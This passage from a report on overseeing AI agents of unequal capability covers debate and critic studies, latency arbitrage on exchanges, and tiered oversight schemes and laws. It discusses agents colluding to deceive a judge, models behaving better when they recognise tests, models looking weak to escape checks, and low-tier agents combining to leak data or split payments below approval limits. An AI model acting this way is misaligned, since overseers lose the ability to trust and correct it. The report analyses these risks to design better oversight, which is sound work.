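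The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The size of the gap in problem-solving did not determine where the critic helped. It helped in a pair of Qwen models 8.5 points apart but not in another pair 13.2 points apart. This pattern comes from only five pairings, so it is a promising hypothesis at best. A single critique achieved most of the benefit, so an operator may not need to run a full debate.

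This result is more hopeful than the 51.7 per cent for Debate, and it comes from newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A capability gap can even help when the stronger model is on the overseer's side. But the critic had no incentive to mislead the judge. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced agents might cooperate to deceive a judge instead of exposing each other's mistakes, and a critic that runs the same model as the agent is an obvious candidate for such cooperation.

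Some tasks do not require a strong overseer. An operator can check whether a new version of a model behaves differently from the old one by giving both versions the same questions and having the same judge rate the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that the judge's errors cancel out if they affect both versions equally. This method would give the operator of a mixed market an easy way to notice that an agent has changed. It would miss changes that the judge cannot detect, and it would fail if a model recognised the questions as a test and behaved differently.

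An overseer that detects deception may still fail to protect a weak agent. In Coffey, Odoi and colleagues' *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), a seller had to get a good price for a used car with a serious hidden fault. A small monitor that could read the seller's reasoning warned the buyer whenever it noticed the seller concealing something. Buyers with a monitor walked away more often, but less capable buyers often accepted a bad deal even after a warning, because they could not use it to make a sensible counter-offer. The same monitor therefore protects strong buyers better than weak ones, and it would need the power to stop a sale to help the weak ones.

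Evidence from practice is scarce. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

In the games, the overseer also has time to look at everything. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that monitoring may not work for agents that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. The Elo formula leaves out speed, but speed is easy to add. Suppose an overseer would catch 76 per cent of an agent's violations if it checked everything the agent did, but can check only a random fifth. It then catches 15 per cent of violations, the same as if it had checked everything done by an agent 500 points stronger than the first.

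## Stock exchanges with fast and slow trading programs

Fast and slow trading programs have shared stock exchanges for many years under the same rules. A trader that can't keep up with the others loses money, much as an overseer that can't keep up with an agent misses violations. Trading programs are much simpler than AI agents, but exchanges record every message to the microsecond (a millionth of a second), and few other mixed populations have left such detailed evidence from a real market.

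### Price-time priority

A trader on a stock exchange can post a limit order, an offer to buy or sell a given number of shares at a given price. The order waits until another trader accepts it or its owner cancels it. The highest waiting offer to buy is the bid, the lowest waiting offer to sell is the ask, and the difference between them is the spread. Traders who post these offers, or quotes, supply liquidity, meaning they let others trade immediately, and they earn the spread in return.

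When a new order could trade with several quotes, the exchange applies price-time priority. The quote with the best price trades first, and ties go to the oldest quote. If A and B both offer shares at 12 and A posted its offer a second earlier, the next buyer at 12 gets A's shares. B can get ahead only by asking for less. Among traders of similar speed, the rule rewards those who offer good prices and commit to them early.

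The exchange also processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) traces both practices to the era of human trading. Exchanges kept the rule when programs replaced people, even though programs can exploit a lead of a few microseconds and people on a trading floor could not.

### How a fast program exploits an outdated quote

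Suppose the bid for a share is 10 and the ask is 12, so the midpoint is 11. A slow program posted the ask. Then the price of a related asset jumps, making the share worth 14.

1. The news reaches a fast program and the slow one at the same moment.
2. After 30 microseconds, the fast program's order to buy at 12 arrives at the exchange.
3. The exchange matches it with the waiting offer. The fast program gains 2 per share and the slow one loses 2.
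4. After 200 microseconds, the slow program's request to cancel arrives, and the exchange replies that it is too late.

Traders call this latency arbitrage, or sniping. Both programs had the same information and drew the same conclusion, so only speed decided the outcome. Firms gain speed by using specialised hardware and microwave links, placing their computers next to the exchange's, and paying for faster data. According to *Engineered Simultaneity* (2026), American exchanges' direct feeds delivered price changes within tens of microseconds in 2015 and 2016, while the consolidated feed took about 1,128 microseconds.

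The owner of a quote has to recover its losses from other customers. Let h be half the spread, J the size of the jump from the midpoint, and q the share of its trades that are snipes. It earns h on an ordinary trade and loses J − h on a snipe, so it breaks even if

(1 − q)h = q(J − h), which simplifies to h = qJ.

In the example, J is 3 and h is 1, so the slow program breaks even when a third of its trades are snipes. If half were snipes, it would have to raise h to 1.5 to break even, and every ordinary investor would pay an extra 0.5 per share.

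Making all the programs equally fast would not solve this. Suppose one of four equally fast programs has posted the quote. Its cancellation arrives first only one time in four, so it loses J − h the other three times. It also gives up a one-in-four chance of earning J − h by sniping someone else's quote. Together these cost it an average of J − h for each piece of news, the same as for a slow program that always gets sniped. Aquilina and colleagues prove that fast and slow programs therefore need the same spread, using a model from *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015). In this model, closing the speed gap changes who profits from sniping but does not make trading cheaper for investors.

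Each firm still has a reason to become faster. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which every firm has to invest in speed to avoid being sniped, and all of them bear the cost.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out failed messages, so they show who won a race but not who lost. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, required the London Stock Exchange to hand over its complete record of messages for 350 large companies. Aquilina and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015.

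They counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same stock at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to trade, so cancellations alone did not count. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second could not be a reaction to the first. The maximum gap allowed averaged about 200 microseconds and never exceeded 500.

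The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Random arrivals would produce fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median lead was 46 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each stock's day but accounted for 22 per cent of the value traded.

The average race was worth about 2 pounds. Together, the races cost traders outside them about 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), or 53 pence on a trade of 10,000 pounds. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17 per cent. They estimate that the races are worth about 60 million pounds a year in Britain and 5 billion dollars a year in stock markets worldwide, though they extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks on one exchange.

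These estimates depend heavily on the time window used to define a race. The reduction in the cost of liquidity would be 7 per cent with a window of 50 microseconds and 42 per cent with a window of 3 milliseconds. The method also misses cases where a slow trader sees that it is too late and doesn't send a message, so it probably undercounts races where the speed gap is widest.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races. The next table shows how much of the trading in races involved these firms and others.

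| Firm that took the quote | Quote from a top-six firm | Quote from another firm |
|---|---|---|
| Top-six firm | 32% | 48% |
| Another firm | 11% | 10% |

Almost half of the trading fits the pattern of a fast program sniping a slower one, but nearly a third was between top-six firms. When a race ended in a trade, top-six firms lost about as much on their quotes (1.70 basis points) as other firms did (1.93). However, the top-six firms were better at avoiding such trades, and tried to cancel in 35 per cent of the races involving their quotes, compared with 8 per cent for other firms.

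The data do not isolate speed completely, because Aquilina and colleagues chose the top six firms by races won rather than measured speed. Firms with similar speed also used it differently. In races, four of the six took five times as much liquidity as they supplied, while the other two supplied more than they took. In the terms used for AI agents, these firms were close in capability but differed in disposition.

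In more recent data, *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) counts an average of 68 latency arbitrage opportunities per stock per day in 120 American stocks between 2010 and 2023. It detects these opportunities from price changes rather than failed messages, so this figure is not comparable with the 537 races in London.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. The exchange collects the orders that arrive during each interval and matches them at a single price, so arriving early in the interval gives an order no advantage.

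In the example, the slow program's cancellation takes 170 microseconds longer to arrive than the fast program's order. The fast program can snipe only if the news comes so late that its order arrives before the interval ends and the cancellation arrives after. If news arrives at random, this happens 0.17 per cent of the time. Even then, rival fast programs bid in the same auction. If they want more shares than the slow program is selling, they push the price up towards 14, and the slow program gets most of what its shares are worth.

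An exchange can run these auctions without knowing how fast any trader is, but the interval between auctions must be long compared with the differences in traders' speeds. With a difference of 3 milliseconds, 3 per cent of news would arrive when only the faster traders could react before the auction.

The London data are strong evidence that the problem exists but only indirect evidence that batch auctions would fix it. The 17 per cent saving comes from a model that assumes competition passes the full benefit on to investors, not from a trial in which some stocks switched to batch auctions.

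### Short delays

The American exchange IEX instead delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds. During the delay, it updates the prices of pegged orders, which follow the wider market at their owners' request. If the slow program's offer were pegged, the exchange could raise the offer's price before the fast program's order took effect.

The delay does not protect an ordinary limit order, because the cancellation has to wait just as long. The fast program's order takes effect after 380 microseconds and the slow program's cancellation after 550, so the fast program still trades before the slow one can cancel.

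An exchange can also delay only the orders that would trade with a waiting quote and let cancellations through immediately. The slow program's cancellation then takes effect after 200 microseconds, well before the fast program's order does. This works only if the delay is longer than the gap in speed, so a program that was 3 milliseconds behind would still cancel too late. Ordinary investors may also try to accept a quote and find that its owner has withdrawn it during the delay.

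Aquilina and colleagues list five delays that exchanges proposed between 2015 and 2019. They found no broad agreement among regulators on whether to intervene.

### Duties on firms and trading halts

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, require firms that use trading algorithms to test each one before using it, including under stressed market conditions, and to introduce it gradually. Firms must also watch for market abuse and set limits that block dangerous orders. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examines how ten such firms met these requirements.

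The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that all ten firms it covers had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated, and some compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to question them. The FCA asked two firms for attestations, formal assurances that they would make the necessary improvements.

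Many firms reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one before using it in a new market. This is a sensible response to population shift. But most firms test their algorithms in their own simulations, which may not show how the algorithms will interact with those of other firms.

Trading halts apply to fast and slow programs alike. After American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour on 6 May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual stocks. Under the current rules, a stock cannot trade outside a band around its recent average price, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. A lead of a few microseconds gives no advantage during a pause. However, the average race in London moved the price far too little to trigger one.

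| Remedy | Whom it binds | Effect on the speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | Everyone | Almost removes it |
| Equal delay for all orders | Everyone | Removes it for pegged orders if the delay is long enough |
| Delay for orders that take quotes | Anyone who accepts a quote | Removes it if the delay exceeds the gap |
| MiFID II duties | Firms that use algorithms | None |
| Trading halts | Everyone | Removes it only during the halt |

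The duties and halts are still useful, because a faulty program can disrupt a market however fast its rivals are. But an operator that wants to protect slow traders from sniping has to change how the exchange handles orders.

### The benefits of fast traders

Defenders of fast trading firms correctly reply that these firms also supply liquidity. The FCA calls algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity, and the top six firms in London supplied 42 per cent of the quotes that traders took in races. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and others, which found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative.

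Aquilina and colleagues point out that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have happened by the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. This timing suggests that investors gained more from the switch to computers than from the later race for speed, although other things changed too.

The defence is therefore a good argument against banning algorithmic traders but a weak one against batch auctions, which still let programs post quotes. A firm that earns money mainly from the spread might even post more quotes, since it would lose less to snipers.

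### Regulators on AI trading agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system, named greater use of AI in financial markets as a concern in April 2025. A year later, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system. But she warned that the risks could grow quickly and said the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

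In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. She also said that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. The possible safeguards she mentioned included market-wide limits, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would restrict or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash.

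Retail customers may be ahead of professionals in using AI agents. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* (2026) reports that at least ten brokers and software vendors connected AI agents to customers' live accounts in the first half of 2026. The FCA's Mills Review, published that year, did not recommend rushing to write new rules.

The Bank worries mainly that AI agents will be too similar, not that some will be more capable than others. Suppose ten agents each have a one-in-ten chance of selling after a piece of news. If they decide independently, at least five sell in about one event in 600. If they all run the same model and always respond alike, all ten sell in about one event in ten. Giving every trader the same leading model would close the capability gap but make such herding more likely.

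Central banks are now studying what makes trading agents' decisions more or less alike. The Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which the banks will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules.

By November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, had warned that trading agents could collude, as well as increase volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A circuit breaker would not stop collusion that kept spreads slightly too wide, because prices would not move enough to trigger it.

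### Speed and general capability

An exchange can measure the speed of trading programs with a single clock at the point where messages arrive. AI models are harder to sort into tiers because no single measure sums up general capability.

Batch auctions avoid the measurement problem by making small differences in speed almost worthless, much as fixed prices make bargaining skill almost worthless. But they do not remove an advantage in understanding. Suppose a company publishes a long report that makes its shares worth 14, and only one AI agent works this out before the next auction. No rival bids the price up, so the agent buys the slow program's shares at 12, just as it would under continuous trading. A longer interval between auctions would help only if the other agents could reach the same conclusion with more time.

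In the model behind the London estimates, the spread under batch auctions no longer has to cover losses from sniping, but it still has to cover losses to traders who know more. Price impact is the movement of prices against the owners of quotes after a trade. Aquilina and colleagues attribute only 31 per cent of it to races. The other 69 per cent came from trading outside races, which batch auctions would not directly address. If AI agents become much better than other traders at interpreting public information, this part could grow.

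An exchange would not want to make that advantage worthless anyway. Prices are more useful to investors if someone has read the report carefully, but hardly more useful if they adjust ten microseconds sooner. A rule that removed all the profit from careful analysis would remove much of the reason to do it.

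## Oversight set by tier, in organisations and in law

Many organisations use tiered oversight, even without a single measure of capability. They sort their AI agents or tasks into classes, fix the rules or checks for each class in advance, and check some classes more closely than others.

The designer of a tiered oversight scheme has to decide what to measure, where to set the boundaries between tiers, what each tier requires and how an agent moves between them. The software company Dayos made these decisions for an agent that handles its internal IT requests. Its scheme is a case study in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

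| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, once the user confirms; a reviewer later audits a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections between systems | The agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, permission changes | People only |

The main benefit is that engineers can spend their time on the requests that most need review. Suppose the agent may work on 900 of 1,000 requests, those in the first two tiers, and engineers have 50 hours for reviews. They would have just over three minutes per request if they reviewed all 900, but ten if they reviewed only the 300 in Tier 2.

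The scheme depends on correct sorting, though. Dayos fixed the tier for each type of request, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each request is, so it helps to decide how closely people check its work. Access requests are in Tier 1 and permission changes are in Tier 3, but the two categories overlap because granting access often means changing a permission. If the agent wrongly put 2 per cent of the 400 harder requests into Tier 1, eight would go through without an engineer. An audit of one in twenty Tier 1 requests would have only a 34 per cent chance of including any of the eight.

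### Separate ratings for capability and permission

Dayos sorted the tasks of a single agent, but a company with many different agents also needs to rate the agents themselves. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, propose two ratings for each system, based on their work at ExxonMobil. The Autonomous Capability Level (C1 to C5) describes what the system can do, and the Allowed Autonomy Level (A1 to A5) describes what it is permitted to do.

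| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) | People's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns and returns results | Does a single task when a person calls it | Run each task |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommends, but does not act | Decide and act |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a set task | Carries out several steps under supervision | Approve or reverse actions |
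| 4 | Plans open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits | Set the goal and limits |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Makes decisions within a policy | Set the policy |

Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits how much autonomy it can have. A C3 system, for example, can't go above A3. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible harm, whether people can reverse it, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level of autonomy. If it is too high even at A1, the company has to redesign the system before using it.

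One ExxonMobil system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent sends the work to specialised agents. One finds the gap, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each of these agents is rated C3 on its own, but together they can break a goal into parts and pursue it, so the system as a whole is C4.

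The system could therefore operate at A4, with nobody approving individual steps. The reviewers chose A3 instead because a bad repair job can corrupt other data that depend on it, or waste a lot of computing. Under A3, a person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. The reviewers could also have chosen A2, under which the system recommends repairs and people carry them out. The company can move the system between A2 and A3 as the ability to undo mistakes changes, without rating the system's capability again.

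A second ExxonMobil system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It is C3 but operates at A2 because its conclusions are hard to check and wrongly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

Both decisions seem sensible, but the first depends heavily on what counts as "reversible". Zheng and colleagues justify A3 partly because people can undo repairs, but they also warn that a bad repair can introduce errors silently, and people can only undo errors they notice. A reviewer who gave more weight to silent errors could reasonably have chosen A2.

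Different reviewers might also disagree about capability. The second system is C3 "with emerging characteristics of C4", and Zheng and colleagues leave measuring how much such ratings vary to future work. Two teams could check this by rating the same twenty systems separately. If they often differed by a level, the tier would depend partly on who did the rating.

### Singapore's framework and Gartner's levels

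Singapore's framework does not itself sort agents into tiers. The first version, which IMDA published in January 2026, asks organisations to consider what an agent's tools and permissions let it do, and how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. It describes four degrees of human involvement:

- The agent proposes each step and a person approves it.
- The agent and a person work together, and the agent needs approval for significant steps.
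- The agent works alone and needs approval only for critical steps or after failures.
- The agent works alone and people may audit it afterwards.

The framework recommends checkpoints for particular actions, such as deleting data permanently, making a payment, or choosing a delivery route twice as long as usual, but doesn't assign agents to tiers. An agent could then work freely for most of the day and still need approval for one payment. This avoids a weakness of tiers for whole agents, which subject an agent's most harmless and most dangerous actions to the same oversight.

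The framework lists factors that make an agent riskier, including access to sensitive data, irreversible actions and complex tasks, but it leaves out the model's capability. Two agents with the same tools, task and instructions would get the same treatment even if one ran on a much stronger model. This is reasonable for accidents, where the possible damage depends mostly on what the agent can reach. But the framework would not have helped the people in Anthropic's market who lost money because their agents were less capable than others with identical permissions.

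Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, describe a related scheme from Singapore's government technology agency. It attaches risks and controls to types of action, such as running code or making transactions, so a system that can do more faces more controls. They are sceptical of an earlier proposal to add controls whenever a system crosses a threshold of autonomy or authority, because these qualities are hard to measure and the thresholds are hard to set.

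Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

The advisory firm Gartner does recommend fixed levels. IT-Online (2026) lists four, each of which adds controls to those below it.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls added |
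|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read certain data and answer its user | Limited access, logging, basic tests |
| Advise | Recommend or draft, while people act | Tests of accuracy, training for users |
| Act with approval | Act after a person approves each action | Security tests, records of approvals, plans for incidents |
| Act autonomously | Act within limits, while people review exceptions | Constant monitoring, quick reversal, automatic shutdown |

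These levels depend on how much an agent does without approval, not on how much harm it could do. An agent that reset passwords without asking anyone would be at the highest level, though its mistakes would be easy to correct. ExxonMobil's data system also fits poorly into these levels, because A3 lets an agent take some reversible actions without approval and Gartner's third level does not.

Gartner blames agent failures on uniform governance, which it says restricts simple agents too much and autonomous ones too little. Staff who find the rules too strict then build their own agents without telling anyone. The earlier example of a single fine for weak and strong agents had the same problem.

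Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps discovered only after incidents. IT-Online gives no data or method behind this prediction. Even if the prediction came true, it would not show that uniform rules had caused the incidents, because a company with a good tier scheme would also demote some agents after incidents.

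### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers cannot inspect every agent, so those in the European Union and California chose something easier to measure, the amount of computing used to train a model.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and counts fine-tuning as well as the original training. It places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars.

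| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft and attack |
| SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| SB 53, extra duties | Those with revenue above 500 million dollars | Publish and follow a safety framework, send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

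SB 53 shortens the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU also has lighter duties for developers of other general-purpose models, and separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. SB 53's future is less certain because Congress might override it. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

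A computing threshold is useful because a developer can estimate before training whether a model will cross it, and because a model cannot affect the result by behaving differently during a test. But the same amount of computing produces more capable models as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years. Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same capability.

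An alternative is to define the top tier directly by capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) does this and sets no computing threshold, so that the boundary can move with technology and with a system's tools and permissions. Such a definition won't go out of date, but a developer can't calculate in advance whether it applies.

The American government also chose to measure capability, but only in cybersecurity. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified test of models' abilities in this area. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set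 this window at 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Participation soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recounts that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. An agent market whose tiers depended on a trait its operator couldn't verify would have the same problem, because a rule meant for one tier would end up applying to all of them.

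Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps together amount to licensing. A developer that has just watched a competitor lose access to its market has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" request, so the argument doesn't rest only on the politics of the think tank, which frequently criticises the administration.

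The government reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Secrecy may make a test harder to game, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the government applies the same threshold to every company.

All of these laws classify models or developers, and none classifies the mix of agents in one setting. Suppose three agents in a market run on small models and a fourth runs on a model above every threshold. The fourth model's developer has to test it and report incidents, but these laws don't require the market's operator to consider the gap in capability between the agents. If the operator replaced all four agents with copies of the strongest, the developer's duties would stay the same, even though the population would no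 longer be mixed.

The laws also place more checks on more capable models, whereas at ExxonMobil a more capable system may qualify for more freedom. Both can be right, because the company worries that a weak system will make mistakes and lawmakers worry about what a strong one could do. An organisation that uses both approaches needs to keep them separate, or one test score will count both for and against the same agent.

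### One model at several levels

Any scheme that gives each model a tier assumes that a model has one level of capability. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops that steer customers towards certain products, for example with sponsored listings or fees that appear late. In each task, exactly one product best meets the user's request. It ran 20 tasks three times each and varied how much the model reasoned before acting.

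| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.7% | Not reported | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |

The score is how often the agent bought the best product. Comparing reasoning levels isolates capability better than most comparisons do, because the model, tools and tasks stay the same. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 38 points. That is about as much as the 40 points gained at low effort by replacing the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra with GPT-5.6-Sol, which raised the score from 11.7 to 51.7 per cent.

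An agent's capability also depends on the software around the model. On a subset of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra's score rose from 11.7 to 66.7 per cent with a harness that made it establish what the user wanted before browsing and check its decision before buying. A register that ranked GPT-5.6-Sol above GPT-5.6-Terra could therefore misrank two agents built on these models that meet in a market.

The obvious solution is to rate the whole configuration: the model, its harness, its tools and the most reasoning its owner can select. An operator that hosts the agents can enforce a limit on reasoning, but in an open market it would need a record from the company that supplies the model. The EU and California thresholds would not reflect a change in reasoning, because they are based on the computing used to train a model, not to run it.

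Even a rating of the whole configuration holds only for similar tasks. With high effort and no steering, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best of 2,112 products in 90 per cent of attempts. With steering, it failed in all 50 attempts, each time buying a product after looking at only the first of 88 pages of results. An operator that had tested it only in the smaller shops would have trusted it too much in this larger one.

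More capable agents were also safer for their owners, because they were harder for others to steer. A tier that restricted the most capable agents would restrict the ones that shop best. For spending money, a minimum capability requirement may make more sense, for instance letting an agent make large purchases without approval only when it runs at high effort.

### Tests that a model recognises

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose it breaks a rule in a share v of ordinary cases, recognises a share r of tests, and breaks no rules in the tests it recognises. Violations will then appear in only (1 − r)v of tests. In the earlier certification example, 59 tests without a failure were enough to show that the failure rate was below 5 per cent. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the same result is consistent with a failure rate as high as 50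 per cent in ordinary use.

How this affects tiers depends on whether a high score brings more checks or more freedom. Where strong models face more checks, a model may benefit from looking weak, as the formal model of hidden capability showed. Where capable systems get more freedom, as at ExxonMobil, a model benefits from looking strong, which is harder to fake because it has to complete the tasks. Tests of conduct are easier to fake under either scheme, since almost any model can follow a rule for the length of a test.

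The strongest defence is to base tiers on facts that don't depend on the agent's behaviour, such as whether it has read-only access. Dayos, IMDA, and Khoo and colleagues all rely largely on such facts. These facts are less useful for deciding whether an agent should get more permissions, because that depends on what the agent would do with them.

Checking real work helps with this, but the checks have to resemble the conditions of the next tier. ExxonMobil can promote a system from A2 to A3 as it grows more confident in the system. At A2, people carry out every action, so a good record shows only how the system behaves when someone is about to read its advice. Auditing a random sample of completed work would give better evidence, as long as the agent can't tell which cases the auditor will choose. Such auditing is safe only if the company can undo any mistakes it finds, as Dayos can with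 its Tier 1 requests.

### Low-tier agents acting together

Suppose one agent may read customer records but not send anything outside the company, and another may send emails outside but not read them. Each could reasonably be in a low tier, but if the first can pass a summary to the second, together they can leak the records. The earlier experiment in which a strong and a weak model wrote vulnerable code together showed a similar problem with capability.

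Zheng and colleagues sensibly rate the whole system when one company has built its agents to work together. Their data system gets C4, although its specialised agents get C3. However, a company may not know in advance which agents will interact. Twenty agents can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and rating every group would take far more work than rating the agents individually.

The company can instead control what passes between the agents. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data could move through a system. The same method could track confidential data, and the company could then block any route from the customer records to the outgoing email. The company needs only a map of the connections to do this, so it doesn't have to predict which agents will cooperate.

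If each agent needs approval only for payments above 1,000 dollars, ten agents can pay one supplier 9,000 dollars in payments of 900 without asking anyone. A daily limit on what all the agents together may pay a supplier would stop this, whether the agents cooperated deliberately or simply made the same mistake.

Neither solution works as well for agents with different owners, because no single company sees all the data and payments. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, avoids part of this problem by confining outside suppliers' agents to those suppliers' own software by default. MSD gives up some useful cooperation so that it can check the system's connections. An open market cannot isolate its agents this way, because they are there to deal with one another.

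### Delegation to a stronger agent

A low-tier agent might ask a higher-tier agent to do something that the low-tier agent is not allowed to do itself. IMDA's updated guidance says that permissions should generally not be transferable and that an agent should never have more authority than the person who authorised it. The guidance acknowledges that current identity systems handle this badly when agents create other agents.

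One strict rule would be to allow an action only if every agent in the chain has permission for it. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the sets of actions that each agent may take, the chain may take only those in

P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₖ.

A read-only agent could then never get a file deleted by asking a more powerful one. But the rule would prevent much legitimate work. ExxonMobil's supervising agent, for example, exists to pass requests to specialists. It would need every permission that any specialist uses, which would make it the kind of all-powerful agent that IMDA warns against.

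ExxonMobil's system passes the user's identity through the supervisor to the tool. This allows a better rule, that an action can go ahead only if both the user who requested it and the specialist that performs it have permission for it. The supervisor can then have few permissions of its own. The rule requires a reliable record of who made the original request, and it still allows a bad action if the supervisor misinterprets a request from a user with broad permissions.

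Limiting an agent's permissions does not stop it from getting help from a stronger model. An agent that is only permitted to give advice can ask a much stronger model what to say, and its advice may become more persuasive without any change in its permissions. In a negotiation, a cheap agent could get its offers from an expensive one. The operator can rate an agent by the strongest model it can call, but only if the operator knows which models the agent can call. An operator that can't find out would be safer assuming that any agent with open internet access can get help from the strongest model on the market.

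### Comparisons of tiered and uniform oversight

None of these schemes comes with a controlled comparison of tiered and uniform oversight. Zheng and colleagues say their two deployments show that the framework is effective, but they report no error rates and leave evaluation to future work. Dayos says that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but this doesn't show that the tiers prevent mistakes. Gartner offers only a forecast. The case for tiers therefore rests mostly on reasoning, such as the calculation of reviewers' time, and on experiments showing that agents differ.

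A company like Dayos could test its tiers properly by randomly assigning requests either to them or to a uniform rule under which an engineer approves everything the agent does, with the same total hours of review for each group. It would add requests with known faults, count how many got through, and measure how long good work had to wait. If uniform review caught 60 per cent of the faults and tiers caught 75 per cent, about 150 faults in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

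Some of the planted faults should look like Tier 1 requests. Otherwise, the test would measure the benefit of giving engineers more time per review but not the harm from putting requests in the wrong tier. The company should also repeat the test with the same model at low and high reasoning effort, to check whether tiers designed for a weak agent still work for a stronger one.

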